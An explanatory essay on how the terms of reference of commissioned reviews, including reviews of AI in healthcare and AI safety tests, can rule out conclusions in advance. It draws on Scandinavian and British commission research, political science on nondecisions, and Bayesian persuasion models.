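# How the terms of a commissioned AI review limit the conclusions it can reach

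## What a mandate is and how it can rule out an answer

A mandate is the written instruction that sets out what a body should examine, for what purpose, within what limits and in what form it should report. Governments write mandates when they order national AI strategies and when they set up safety institutes, which are state-backed technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI systems. International organisations write them for scientific panels on AI. AI companies write something similar for themselves when they publish policies on which severe risks they will assess and how they will respond. In each case, whoever writes the mandate chooses the question before anyone gathers evidence, and that choice can rule out some answers. If a minister asks a review panel how to spread a technology, its members will find it awkward to reply that the country should wait.

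Mandates could rule out answers before AI existed. This is easiest to see in public inquiries and commissions, where the law spells out who writes the mandate and what goes into it.

### Who writes mandates, and their usual parts

The person or body that orders the work, the commissioner, usually writes the mandate or approves its final wording. For a statutory public inquiry in the United Kingdom, the commissioner is a minister. Under section 5 of the Inquiries Act, *Setting-up date and terms of reference* (2005), the minister must set out the terms of reference, the formal document that contains the mandate, before the inquiry's official start date. The inquiry may not consider evidence until that date. The minister must consult the chair and can amend the terms later if the public interest requires it. Some chairs also consult other people. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Terms of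 Reference FAQs*, the chair of that inquiry, which concerns deaths in mental health care in Essex, received 61 responses before she proposed terms to the minister, who made the decision.

The US Congress writes the mandates of commissions it creates into statute. Straus (2022), in *Designing Congressional Commissions*, a Congressional Research Service guide for legislators, counted 168 commissions created this way between 1989 and 2020. The US National Academies, which produce a large share of the scientific advice that federal agencies pay for, negotiate their mandates with the sponsor. Their staff and boards agree on a "statement of task" with the sponsor before they pick any committee members, then use it to decide what expertise the committee needs.

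Seven parts turn up again and again, though few mandates label them or contain them all.

The purpose clause states the goal the work must serve. Congress set up a Commission on North American Energy Freedom to recommend an energy policy that "will achieve energy self-sufficiency by 2025" for Canada, Mexico and the United States. Its members could debate how to reach that goal, but Congress had already decided that it was worth the cost.

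The wording of a mandate's questions can also rule out an answer. The Antitrust Modernization Commission had to examine "whether the need exists to modernize the antitrust laws", so it could answer "no". A question about how to modernize them would not have allowed that answer.

The scope sets which subjects a review covers, and a scope exclusion is a clause that puts a subject outside it. Safety reviews often also have a hazard list, which names dangers the assessment must cover and may or may not require it to look for others. The closest parallel in Straus's survey is the statute behind the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, in which Congress named 22 factors for the members to investigate. A list that long mostly adds work, but reviewers given a short list and no duty to look further can miss dangers that aren't on it.

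A mandate can also limit the evidence that members can obtain. Straus found only 12 congressional commissions since 1989 with the power to issue subpoenas, and one of them, on gambling, could demand documents but could not compel witnesses to testify. A commission without subpoena power may have no recourse when an agency ignores its requests.

The National Commission on the Cost of Higher Education had less than six months to report, while the Antitrust Modernization Commission had three years or more. Appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices can take six months, so if the deadline is a fixed calendar date, setup can use up most of the working time.

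The last part is the output rule, a clause on what kind of statement the report may make. British ministers must specify whether an inquiry is to make recommendations. Congress went further with its Commission to Study the Potential Creation of a National Women's History Museum. The statute required the members to submit a legislative plan "to establish and construct the Museum", even though the commission's name suggests an open question. The members could perhaps have reported that the museum was a bad idea, but they would still have had to submit the plan.

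### Foreclosure

Foreclosure occurs when a mandate rules out a possible conclusion before anyone has considered the evidence. A conclusion is reachable if a body could state it while keeping to its mandate, provided the evidence supported it. Foreclosure does not depend on motive, so a commissioner who leaves out a subject to save money forecloses just as much as one who fears the answer.

A mandate can limit a review's conclusions to different degrees, and the strictest bar a conclusion in their text. British inquiries are the clearest example, because a panel's powers are "exercisable only within the inquiry's terms of reference". The National Academies get close to the same result through peer review. According to their *Principles and practices that guide our work*, reviewers check that a report answers its statement of task "without exceeding it". The same principles commit the Academies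 to refusing work that appears to have a foregone conclusion, which is a real safeguard, provided somebody notices the problem in time and the institution can afford to turn the sponsor away.

The terms of a review can also permit a conclusion without asking for it. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* (2005), a British inquiry panel may make recommendations even if the minister's terms did not call for any. But a member has to think of such a conclusion, spend scarce time on it and persuade colleagues to include it in a report that will satisfy the commissioner without it.

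Finally, a mandate can permit a conclusion but not allow enough time or evidence to reach it. Straus warns legislators that a commission on a short deadline "may not be able to fulfill its statutory mandate". This kind of limit is probably the hardest to detect from outside, because the mandate's wording can still be broad. To see the problem, a reader has to know how long the necessary study would take.

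### A worked example: the hospital review

Suppose that a health minister orders a review of AI in hospitals, on these invented terms:

- Purpose: to advise the minister how hospitals can adopt AI faster.
- Questions: which barriers slow adoption, and how can hospitals remove them?
- Scope: AI tools that the medical regulator has already approved. Hospital staffing and the approval rules themselves lie outside the review.
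- Hazards: breaches of privacy, and tools that work worse for some groups of patients.
- Evidence: published studies, and submissions from hospitals and suppliers.
- Deadline: four months.
- Output: up to ten recommendations. Each must serve the purpose, and hospital managers must be able to carry it out under present law.

Before anyone has read a single study, the evidence might turn out to support any of the following, and several of them at once:

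1. Hospitals should buy AI tools jointly, because separate purchasing causes most of the delay.
2. Each hospital should check a tool on its own patients before relying on it.
3. Hospitals should not adopt these tools yet.
4. The same money would help patients more if hospitals spent it on nurses.
5. The regulator should demand stronger trials before it approves a tool.
6. Doctors who lean on the tools lose some of their skill at reading scans unaided.
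7. Patients fare no better a year after a hospital installs the tools.
8. Parliament should make suppliers liable when their tools cause harm.

The purpose and the questions weigh against conclusion 3, that hospitals should wait, because the minister wants to know how to proceed with adoption. On their own, they would still allow the members to add that conclusion. The output rule prevents the members from recommending a wait, since every recommendation must serve faster adoption. They could still describe their doubts in the body of the report, where a busy minister is less likely to read them.

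The scope exclusions bar conclusions 4 and 5 outright. Conclusion 6 is also permitted but not asked for, because it concerns a danger outside the hazard list. Members may look for such dangers, but nobody is assigned to. The terms permit conclusion 7, but it is impracticable if no one has yet published a comparison of patients over a full year, because the members cannot run one in four months and the suppliers who send in submissions have little reason to volunteer one. The output rule also bars conclusion 8 as a recommendation, because hospital managers cannot change the law on liability.

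The mandate still allows conclusions 1 and 2. Members who privately believe conclusion 3 can work part of it into conclusion 2 by arguing that local checks build the trust that adoption needs. Their report would then look like a mild endorsement with safeguards. Someone who reads only the report cannot tell whether the members considered waiting and rejected it, or never felt free to consider it.

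The example is deliberately extreme, since few real mandates combine so many strict clauses, but its purpose clause is realistic. In September 2025 the British government announced a review of AI in healthcare under the title *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. On its page for the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, the government says the commission is meant to advise the regulator of medicines and medical devices on a new regulatory framework, and also to help deliver the government's ten-year health plan and "drive economic growth" in the life sciences.

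This mandate was much wider than the invented one. Its main subject was the rules for AI in healthcare, which the hospital review could not address. When the government presented the final report of the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, it included safe and effective technology in its description of the mission. The commission could therefore call for tougher rules. It would have been harder to conclude that the National Health Service should not try to become the most AI-enabled health system, because the mission included support for that ambition.

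The members made 44 recommendations. The regulator published the *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) in October, and ministers accepted every one, as reported in Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). One would expect full acceptance if the advice was good, but also if the mandate had left little room for unwelcome advice, so the acceptance rate alone is weak evidence either way.

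### Other ways to get a convenient answer

A commissioner who wants a particular result can appoint friendly members, which changes who interprets the evidence but not the mandate. One way to distinguish this from foreclosure is to imagine giving the same mandate to the members' fiercest critics. If the critics would reach the missing conclusion, the appointments were to blame. If they could not state it either without breaking their terms, the mandate foreclosed it. In practice the two can be linked, as they are at the National Academies, where the statement of task shapes the choice of members.

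Suppressing a finished report also differs from foreclosure, because people have already reached the conclusion. The writers remember the draft and one of them may leak it, whereas foreclosure means no such draft is ever written. The National Academies promise never to take down past reports that passed their review. This protects readers against one form of suppression but doesn't help with questions that no sponsor asked.

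The effect of a mandate is more easily confused with psychological framing, since both depend on wording. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

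The change in description had a large effect, but both versions listed both programmes, and anyone could pick either. A questionnaire that listed only one would have foreclosed the other. An expert who knows about framing can check for it by restating the problem in other words and seeing whether the answer changes, but this does not help members whose terms forbid the answer. A single mandate can both frame a question and foreclose answers to it. A word like "accelerate" in a title probably has some framing effect even where the clauses underneath leave every option open.

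### Where the idea comes from

Political scientists worked out the general version of this problem around 1960, while arguing about how to tell who holds power. Robert Dahl had studied contested decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded whose preferences won. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. His critics replied that this method misses issues that never come up for decision.

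The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had already supplied much of the basis for this argument. In his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), he called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". He also pointed out that one of the surest ways to stop a conflict is to provide no arena for it, or to create no public agency with the power to act on it. His line "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out", which people still quote, appeared three years later in *The Displacement of Conflicts* (1960), a chapter of his book on American democracy.

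Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned this into a direct challenge to Dahl in 1962. Their 1963 paper, *Decisions and Nondecisions*, defined "nondecision-making" as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Using a mandate to rule out an answer is a related practice, smaller in scale and unusually well documented. Most nondecisions are hard to study because they leave no trace, but a mandate has a date, an author and a wording, so anyone can compare its clauses with the conclusions that the evidence might have supported.

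Schattschneider thought that institutions exist to discriminate among conflicts, and that none is neutral towards all of them. By the same reasoning, every mandate rules out some answers, because a body that had to examine everything would never finish. Ruling out a conclusion is therefore not proof of misconduct. The case for narrow mandates also deserves separate consideration, alongside the case for open-question mandates, which let the body determine the goal, the hazards and the options.

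Bachrach and Baratz imagine a sentry who orders an approaching man to halt or be shot. The man stops, but only because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries. The threat did not make him stop, so the sentry exercised no power. Experts who keep to their terms may be like that soldier. They may regard staying within the question as ordinary professional conduct, in which case the option is excluded without any threat from the commissioner, and nobody involved would say there had been pressure.

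### The argument in four premises

The worry about commissioned AI reviews then comes down to an argument with four premises.

1. The text of the mandate excludes some conclusions. The obvious objection is that most mandates are loosely worded, and a determined chair can read a broad question into a narrow clause or ask the commissioner to amend it.
2. The experts keep to the text. Against this, eminent members have reputations of their own to protect and may lose little by adding an unwelcome paragraph.
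3. Readers take the report as an answer to the wider question. But the terms are usually public, and a competent reader can discount a report on how to adopt AI when the issue is whether to.
4. No other body answers the excluded question in time. Yet universities, legislatures, journalists and foreign governments are all free to take it up.

If all four hold, the decision-maker has no considered answer on the option and may believe that the experts looked at it and chose not to pursue it.

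The argument needs all four premises, so it is more fragile than it sounds. If each premise held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold together in only about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The premises are surely not independent, though. A government that writes a narrow mandate may also run the only agency with access to the relevant AI systems, so the first and fourth premises tend to hold together. Schattschneider's remark about providing no arena is about the fourth premise.

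How much the argument depends on each premise also varies with how strongly the mandate rules out a conclusion. If the text bars the conclusion, the second premise requires only that experts obey an explicit rule, which is easy to believe. If the text merely does not ask for the conclusion, experts break no rule by stating it, so the argument works only if they hold back anyway. If the mandate makes the conclusion impracticable, the experts' willingness hardly matters, because they could not support it even if they wanted to. The argument then depends mainly on whether some other body has the time and access to do the work.

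## Do commissioners steer experts through the mandate, and do experts comply?

The terms of a commissioned review limit its conclusions only if the experts keep to them. Commissioners don't strictly have to want a particular result, since a carelessly worded mandate rules out as much as a calculated one. But it helps to know whether ministers and officials take care over the wording, because if they do, they presumably expect experts to respect it. Political scientists have studied both steering and compliance in ordinary government commissions, above all in Norway and Sweden, where temporary commissions prepare much of national policy and publish their reports.

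### Norway: steering before the work starts

Norwegian commissions study policy problems and recommend solutions. The responsible ministry drafts a commission's terms of reference, the Cabinet discusses and approves them, and parliament has no vote. Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021), in *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, asked how governments use this power. They interviewed 11 academics and 15 civil servants, most of whom had experience with at least two commissions. They also built a dataset of 413 commissions that reported between 1990 and 2018 and had at least one academic member.

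The researchers expected politicians to steer a commission before it started work. A minister who leans on a sitting commission risks the credibility that makes outside advice useful, and an academic with a university post is free to complain in public. Careful drafting of the mandate attracts less notice. The interviews fitted this expectation. None of the civil servants could recall a minister trying to intervene while a commission was at work, but several said ministers had shaped the mandate and the choice of members beforehand.

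An official in the Ministry of Health said that politicians had laid down "concretely which alternatives to look at". The commission had to assess whether a programme should continue, and the official thought it "pretty explicit that we were supposed to propose cuts". The mandate's wording allowed either answer, but the official took it as an instruction. Experts may therefore be complying with what they think the commissioner wants as well as with what the mandate says.

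Civil servants write the first draft of the mandate, and one academic member called its design "an important instrument of power". A ministry official summed up the Ministry of Finance's approach as "the questions you ask determine the answers you get".

Unlike politicians, civil servants also keep steering the experts after the work has begun. The ministry chooses the secretariat, which usually does much of the writing. One academic found that the secretariat had rewritten a chapter between meetings and deleted points that the members had agreed on. Another, who chaired a commission for the Ministry of Finance, told the secretaries to take instructions from the chair and not from the ministry, and "they got furious". Such incidents are some evidence that a mandate doesn't settle the outcome, because if it did, the ministry would not have needed to rewrite chapters.

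The statistical part of the study did not measure the wording of mandates. Hesstvedt and Christensen counted three things that they could identify from the commissions' reports:

- Academics who had served on several commissions but only ever for one political bloc. The average commission had 0.57 of them, out of 2.55 academics.
- Secretaries who worked for the ministry that appointed the commission. There were 1.72 of them on average, out of 3.5 secretaries.
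- Senior ministry officials who sat as members, of whom there were 0.53 on average.

Commissions under the Ministry of Finance scored significantly higher on all three counts than commissions under other ministries. The first count probably overstates partisanship, because one bloc can pick the same academic twice by chance, especially if it stays in office for several years. More importantly, all three counts measure who does the work, so we can't tell from them whether a ministry that fills a secretariat with its own staff also writes narrow mandates.

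The evidence that Norwegian commissioners steer experts through the mandate rests on the recollections of 26 people. Their accounts are enough to establish that the practice exists and that insiders regard it as normal, but not how often it happens. The finding that politicians don't interfere once a commission is working should be treated with some caution, because civil servants may be reluctant to tell a researcher that their minister did.

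Hesstvedt and Christensen did not test whether any of this steering changed the advice, but they point to one reason it might. Ministries appoint commissions repeatedly, so they can invite back the academics who proved sympathetic and drop the others. An academic who hopes for another appointment has a motive to stay within the question, even if nobody mentions it.

### Sweden: more directives, but not clearly stricter ones

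In Sweden the terms of reference are called a directive. The Cabinet formally decides on each one, but in practice the responsible ministry usually does, according to a report on Scandinavian inquiries for the Scottish Parliament. Some directives settle the goal outright, so the inquiry examines only how to reach it. The Local's *Sweden Democrat judge appointed to lead asylum inquiry* reports that the government recently asked a judge to examine how to change the law so that asylum seekers could no longer get permanent residency.

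Swedish researchers have suspected for decades that governments are increasing their control over commissions. Gunnarsson and Lemne (1998), in *Kommittéerna och bofinken*, a report for an expert group on public finance, summarise a thesis by Jan Johansson, which concluded that this control grew between 1955 and 1989, mainly in its formal aspects. His evidence included new standing instructions for every commission, which are part of a mandate, and two changes that are not, a rise in one-person inquiries and more ministry officials among the members.

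The fullest figures for later years come from Dahlström, Lundberg and Pronin's *Det statliga kommittéväsendets förändring 1990–2016* (2019), which covers 2,086 commissions, nearly all of those that made proposals or explicit recommendations in that period. A Swedish government can issue further directives to a working commission to add to the original, change it or withdraw it. In 1990 the average commission received 1.1 directives. The average peaked at 1.8 for commissions that began in 2006 and was 1.4 for those that began in 2016. Dahlström and colleagues conclude that governments now steer commissions somewhat more actively.

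These numbers do not show how often ministers close off answers, because a supplementary directive can simply extend a deadline. The government's own drafting guide, Regeringskansliet's *Hur kommittédirektiv utformas* (1994), includes a model text for that purpose. Other supplementary directives widen the work. Gunnarsson and Lemne read all 21 supplementary directives that the government issued in 1997 and found that 20 of them added at least one new task. The remaining one cut the original mandate back heavily because the government had given the subject to another inquiry. If 1997 was typical, a rising number of directives means that commissions get more to do, and perhaps less time for each part of it.

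It is unclear whether directives have become longer or more binding. Dahlström and colleagues say that the content of directives may have become more specific over time, but that they could not take this into account. Gunnarsson and Lemne did study content, but only for 1997, so their work cannot show a trend. The 133 new directives that year contained an average of 3.6 separate questions and allowed an average of 13 months. Half of them asked for proposals in some form. Their main complaint was that directives were often vague and open to several readings. Vague directives can waste a commission's time but exclude little, which suggests that governments do not write tight mandates as a matter of course.

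### Do the experts obey?

The same Swedish report contains unusually direct evidence on whether commissions follow their instructions. In 1997 the government gave standing instructions to almost every new commission. Commissions had to consider how their proposals would affect the regions, gender equality and crime, and to examine whether the state should be carrying out the activity at all. The last requirement resembles a small open-question mandate, because it makes the experts consider whether the state should stop.

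Gunnarsson and Lemne asked outside reviewers to assess 20 final reports from 1996 and 1997. Commissions had only in exceptional cases dealt with the standing instructions in depth or worked them into their analysis. Most that mentioned them did so in general terms in a separate section. One reviewer inferred that the government had accepted this, since an inquiry had ignored nearly all the instructions without visible consequence. So experts do depart from the text of their mandates, at least where the text is boilerplate and nobody checks compliance.

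The way they departed from it is less encouraging. One of the 20 reports dealt with the voluntary organisations that support Sweden's defence. The inquiry was told to question the state's involvement with them, but replied that it had reason enough not to, because parliament and the government had supported the organisations for so many years. The reviewer called this close to a circular proof. The mandate had allowed a conclusion and even asked the inquiry to consider it, but the inquiry ruled it out in deference to what it took to be the commissioner's opinion. Like the Norwegian health official, these experts seem to have responded to a wish that the mandate did not state.

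Dissent in Swedish commissions has become less common, but this may reflect changes in their membership rather than more compliant experts. The share of commissions in which at least one member entered a formal reservation fell from 24% in 1990 to 5% in 2016, according to Dahlström and colleagues. The share with at least one separate statement, a milder form of disagreement, fell from 42% to about 27%. By 2016 about 90% of inquiries had a single investigator instead of a group of members, and a single investigator has no colleagues to dissent from. Politicians, who had entered many of the reservations in the past, fell from 12% of the people involved in 1990 to 2% in 2016. Dahlström and colleagues think the politicians' departure is a likely explanation for the decline in dissent, but allow that commissions may simply agree more often.

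Even experts who want to dissent would find it hard to use these statements to challenge the mandate. Under the Swedish rules, an outside expert attached to an inquiry may append a statement only if the commission approves, and only on questions within the expert's assignment. An objection that the government had asked the wrong question would probably fall outside that assignment.

Deadlines may limit a commission more effectively than the wording of its mandate. According to Petersson (2016), in *Rational Politics*, governments in the 1960s expected commissions to investigate policy alternatives and their consequences thoroughly, but since the 1980s governments have told them to finish sooner and write shorter reports. Most of this change seems to have come before 1990, because Dahlström and colleagues found that the average inquiry took between 14 and 20 months throughout the period they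 studied, with no dramatic decline. In their review of the system in the late 1990s, the Swedish parliament's auditors (Riksdagens revisorer) warned that pressure for quick results can lead ministries to define the subject narrowly. A ministry can then narrow the question to fit the time available, even if it doesn't fear any particular answer.

### Britain: motives, and contact outside the text

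British ministers often ask an outsider to lead an independent review, which, unlike a statutory inquiry, has no dedicated legal framework. In *Reviewing reviews*, a study for the London think tank the Institute for Government, Paxton and Rutter (2025) found no official guidance on how to set one up. They sampled 66 reviews that reported between 2010 and 2024 and interviewed several people who had led or commissioned reviews. Most interviewees were prominent reviewers with an interest in seeing reviews succeed, so the study is better on how reviews gain influence than on how often ministers constrain them.

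The ministers' motives varied a lot, and some gave them more reason than others to write a narrow mandate. Some ministers already know what they want and use a review to win consent for it, so they have an interest in a narrow question. Others want help understanding a problem, as with Dame Carol Black's review of the illegal drugs market, and a narrow mandate would defeat that purpose. A minister who wants to put off a decision cares mainly about the deadline. The Browne review of university fees and the Airports Commission, which studied where to add runway capacity, both had deadlines after a general election.

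Gordon Brown's 2002 review of health funding is the clearest example of a commissioner who wanted a particular result. As chancellor, Brown intended to pay for higher health spending by raising National Insurance, a tax on earnings, and the review was to provide the basis for this. According to Paxton and Rutter, he chose the banker Sir Derek Wanless to lead it over Adair Turner, who wanted to ask more fundamental questions about the health service.

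The story shows that a commissioner can care about the question as much as the answer. It also suggests that Brown did not trust the terms of reference alone to hold a reviewer to the question, since otherwise it would hardly have mattered which of the two men he appointed. On that reading, he chose Wanless to avoid a reviewer who might have tried to reopen the mandate. However, this is one brief account of a private decision, and Brown may have had other reasons for his choice.

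British practice also differs from the Norwegian picture of ministers who stand back once the work begins. Ed Balls, who advised Brown at the Treasury, told Paxton and Rutter that keeping in touch with a reviewer's thinking as it developed was an important part of an adviser's job. Some reviewers negotiated their recommendations with the department while drafting them, so that the department could accept them straight away. Paxton and Rutter advise departments to set expectations in private discussions or correspondence as well as in the terms of reference.

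This is sensible advice for a government that wants to use the report, but following it makes the published terms a less reliable guide to what a review was free to say. A reviewer may have informally agreed to leave a subject alone, or a commissioner may have told the reviewer that a strict clause did not matter. The later sections compare the clauses of AI review mandates with the possible conclusions, so they will miss some limits and overstate others.

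Experts can keep to their terms and still tell ministers something they do not want to hear. In 2015 the Airports Commission recommended a third runway at Heathrow, which the prime minister did not want. Its chair, Sir Howard Davies, told Paxton and Rutter that the prime minister reacted as though "a case of Salmonella had broken out at the kitchens in Eton". The commission had stayed within its mandate. It had been asked where to put a runway, and on the evidence it chose a site where the plan angered voters. A government that wants to avoid such an answer has to exclude it in the mandate, appoint different people or delay once the report is out. Construction at Heathrow had still not begun ten years later.

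### The Pensions Commission asks for a different question

The best counter-example to the claim that experts comply is the Pensions Commission, a three-member body that the Labour government set up in the early 2000s. Its chair was Adair Turner, whom Brown had passed over for the health review. Ministers had asked the commission to look at the closure of company pension schemes in the private sector. After a first phase of gathering evidence, the members concluded that a much bigger problem was that few private-sector employees had access to any employer-supported pension scheme.

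They went back to ministers and said that the question they had been given was not the key one, rather than answering it and leaving the larger problem to a final chapter. The government let them broaden their scope. They mainly proposed that employers should automatically enrol workers in a pension and contribute to it. They combined this with other measures, including a higher state pension age, and the policy survived the change of government in 2010. Paxton and Rutter count the review among the most successful of its kind.

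So a mandate can be open to revision, and sufficiently confident experts will sometimes ask to change it. The case is limited evidence for this, however. The members asked the commissioner to change their terms rather than overriding them, and ministers could have refused. The case is also a famous success, whereas a failed request would probably have left no record beyond a few emails. The reviewers whom Paxton and Rutter consulted disagreed about whether trying to negotiate the terms is worth the effort.

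In a milder case, the terms of Carol Black's drugs review changed between its two parts. Each part had its own terms of reference, and the second set built on the first part's findings. This arrangement lets evidence influence the question without anyone having to admit that the original question was wrong. But the commissioner still writes the second mandate and can leave out whatever proved uncomfortable in the first part.

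### What lets a body widen its terms

Unlike most reviews, the Pensions Commission had members with enough standing to tell ministers that they had asked the wrong question. That standing comes partly from reputation and partly from not needing the work. An academic who hopes for another appointment, or an official on loan from the ministry, has more to lose. But whoever commissions a review can anticipate such a challenge, as Brown apparently did with Turner, so the people most likely to challenge a narrow mandate may never be given one.

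The members also had almost three years, partly because Brown hoped to bury their findings. He agreed to the commission on condition that its final report came out after the 2005 election, when he expected to be in a stronger position. The delay gave the members time to work out that the question was wrong, consult the public and persuade the opposition. Most reviews have far less time. More than half of the 66 in Paxton and Rutter's sample took under a year from commission to publication, and Lord Darzi's 2024 review of the National Health Service in England took about two months. Carol Black told Paxton and Rutter that a review usually needs a year to go through all the stages. A team with only two months has little time to dispute its terms.

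An interim report helps because it makes the evidence public before the recommendations are final. The Pensions Commission published its evidence first, to build agreement that it had identified the right problem. After that, ministers who refused to widen the scope would have had to explain why they preferred the smaller question. A review that reports only once lacks this leverage, because readers learn of the larger problem only after the members have finished. Publishing early is also risky for the reviewers, because it gives opponents time to organise.

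Any agreement about what a review may cover depends on a minister who is willing to make it and is still in office when the report arrives. Michael Gove commissioned a national food strategy from Henry Dimbleby in 2018. When Dimbleby delivered it in 2021, another minister had the job and largely rejected the recommendations. An informal agreement about scope is even more fragile than a formal commission, because a successor can point to the original terms.

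A government could make such revisions routine. Riksdagens revisorer recommended that Swedish ministries discuss the directive with the person who would lead the inquiry. When consulted on the findings, the Swedish employers' confederation went further and asked that inquiries be free to take up any issue relevant to their purpose, even if the directive did not clearly include it. This would have allowed inquiries a broader scope without changing their purpose. For example, an inquiry into how to end permanent residency could have examined more of the consequences, but it would still have had to explain how to end it.

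## How the choice of question can steer an honest analyst

Experts who cannot get their terms changed may hope that readers will make allowances for a narrow question, contrary to the third premise of the argument. Economists have shown that the choice of question can change the decision even when the reader is about as well placed to make those allowances as possible. In the case they analysed, nobody lies or hides a result, and the reader knows exactly which question the commissioner chose and why.

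### A safety test with honest analysts

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The paper's numbers can also be used for a safety test. Suppose a company wants a regulator to approve an AI system, whether or not it is safe enough. Both believe there is a 30% chance that it is. The regulator considers a wrong approval exactly as bad as a wrong refusal, so it approves if the chance of safety is at least 50%. The company commissions a test from independent analysts and writes their mandate, which the regulator reads. The analysts then publish whatever they find.

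With no test, the regulator always refuses, because 30% is less than 50%. With a test that perfectly separates safe systems from unsafe ones, it approves 30% of the time. The company can win approval more often by commissioning a weaker test, which passes every safe system and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. A hazard list could produce such a test. If each unsafe system has one dangerous fault, and the list covers the faults of 4/7 of them, analysts who find every listed fault will still pass the other 3/7.

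Out of 100 such systems, 30 are safe and all of them pass. Of the 70 unsafe systems, 40 fail and 30 pass (70 × 3/7 = 30). Half of the 60 systems that pass are safe, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for approval. The company gets approval 60% of the time, twice as often as with the perfect test.

The company could not do better than this against a regulator who reasons correctly. At least half of the approved systems have to be safe, and only 30 in 100 systems are, so the regulator can approve at most 60. More generally, if the prior chance of safety is *p* and the regulator approves only when the chance of safety is at least *t*, where *t* is greater than *p*, the highest approval rate a test can achieve is *p*/*t*. A regulator who thought a wrong approval three times as bad as a wrong refusal would require a 75% chance of safety, so the company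 could get approval at most 40% of the time.

The regulator updates correctly on the evidence. A pass raises its estimate from 30% to 50%, and a fail lowers it to zero. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these average to the original estimate (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%), as correct updating requires. The company gains because a pass is just strong enough evidence to change the regulator's decision, while a fail leaves it no worse off, as the regulator would have refused anyway.

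The company's test neither helps nor harms the regulator. Without a test, the regulator refuses every system and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the company's test, it correctly refuses 40 unsafe systems and correctly approves 30 safe ones, so it is again right in 70 cases. A perfect test would have made it right every time. The regulator loses the information that a different mandate would have produced.

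The result does not depend on the regulator approving when the chance of safety is exactly 50%. If the test passed 29 unsafe systems instead of 30, a pass would mean a 51% chance of safety, and the company would still get approval 59% of the time. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that in most models of this kind, the commissioner's payoff does not depend on how the reader breaks a tie.

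If the prior had been 50% or higher, the company would have done best to commission no test, because the regulator would have approved without one. A commissioner who benefits from the default decision has no reason to ask a question that might change it.

### A reader who takes a pass as proof

Now suppose the regulator does not know how the company designed the test and thinks a pass proves safety. The table compares this trusting regulator with an informed one for 100 systems, 30 of which are safe.

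| Test | Systems that pass | Share of passes that are safe | Informed regulator approves | Trusting regulator approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every unsafe system | 30 | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| Passes 3/7 of unsafe systems | 60 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| Passes half of unsafe systems | 65 | 46% | 0 | 65 |
| Passes everything | 100 | 30% | 0 | 100 |

With the 3/7 test, both regulators approve the same 60 systems, but only the informed one knows that half of them are unsafe and so has a reason to monitor them or limit their use. The trusting regulator is also much easier to exploit, because the company can get approval every time by commissioning a test that every system passes, which an informed regulator would ignore.

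A reader who doesn't know the design could in principle learn it from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies a reader who learns over repeated rounds how often each of a sender's messages goes with each true state. Test results alone are not enough to learn this, so a regulator would also need to find out which of the systems that passed later proved unsafe. This is feasible when failures are frequent and visible, but not when the failure is a rare catastrophe or the review happens only once.

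There is some evidence that people behave roughly as the model predicts. *Competition in Persuasion*, a laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, found strong support for the version with a single sender. Senders chose tests that sometimes gave misleading results, and receivers followed the recommendations. But experimenters explain the rules of the game to their subjects, while someone who reads the summary of a government review may never look at its terms of reference.

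### When the best option is not on the list

In the safety test, the regulator at least knows what it is uncertain about. A mandate can also leave out an option altogether, which is much harder for a reader to adjust for.

Suppose that a health ministry asks analysts to compare three ways of introducing an AI tool that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. The analysts estimate the net benefit of each, compared with present practice, and get every figure right:

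- Introduce it everywhere at once: £15 million.
- Introduce it everywhere, with a nurse checking each decision: £40 million.
- Introduce it in ten hospitals first: £30 million.

They truthfully rank the nurse-checked version first. The ministry did not ask about spending the same money on more nurses, which would have produced £70 million of benefit. If the minister follows the advice, patients lose £30 million of benefit compared with the best option. The report doesn't show that loss, and an auditor who checked every figure would find no error. More precise estimates of the three listed options wouldn't reveal the loss either.

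If extra nurses had been worth only £20 million, the analysts would have written the same report, and their advice would have been the best available. So a reader cannot tell from the report whether the omission cost £30 million or nothing. A reader who knows the design of the 3/7 test can calculate how much evidence a pass provides, but a reader of this report has to think of the missing option and then find someone to estimate its value.

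People are not good at noticing such gaps, according to experiments that Gettys (1983) describes in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*. Students at the University of Oklahoma had to suggest solutions to a campus parking shortage. A typical student produced two or three good ideas, out of at least 25 that the researchers had identified. In a follow-up that paid students for ideas, they did about as badly, and their median estimates of how many good ideas they had missed were only 2.5 to 3. Gettys compared the problem to high blood pressure, a disease that patients do not notice. Psychologists have also studied incomplete lists of hazards, where failing to notice gaps could affect safety.

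These students had to invent options, but readers of a review may already know the option that the commissioner left out. Almost anyone who reads a report on how to adopt AI can think of not adopting it. So leaving out an option probably matters most when the option is technical or unfamiliar, or when nobody with a public voice is promoting it. When the option is familiar, the reader's main difficulty is that no one has worked out what it would be worth.

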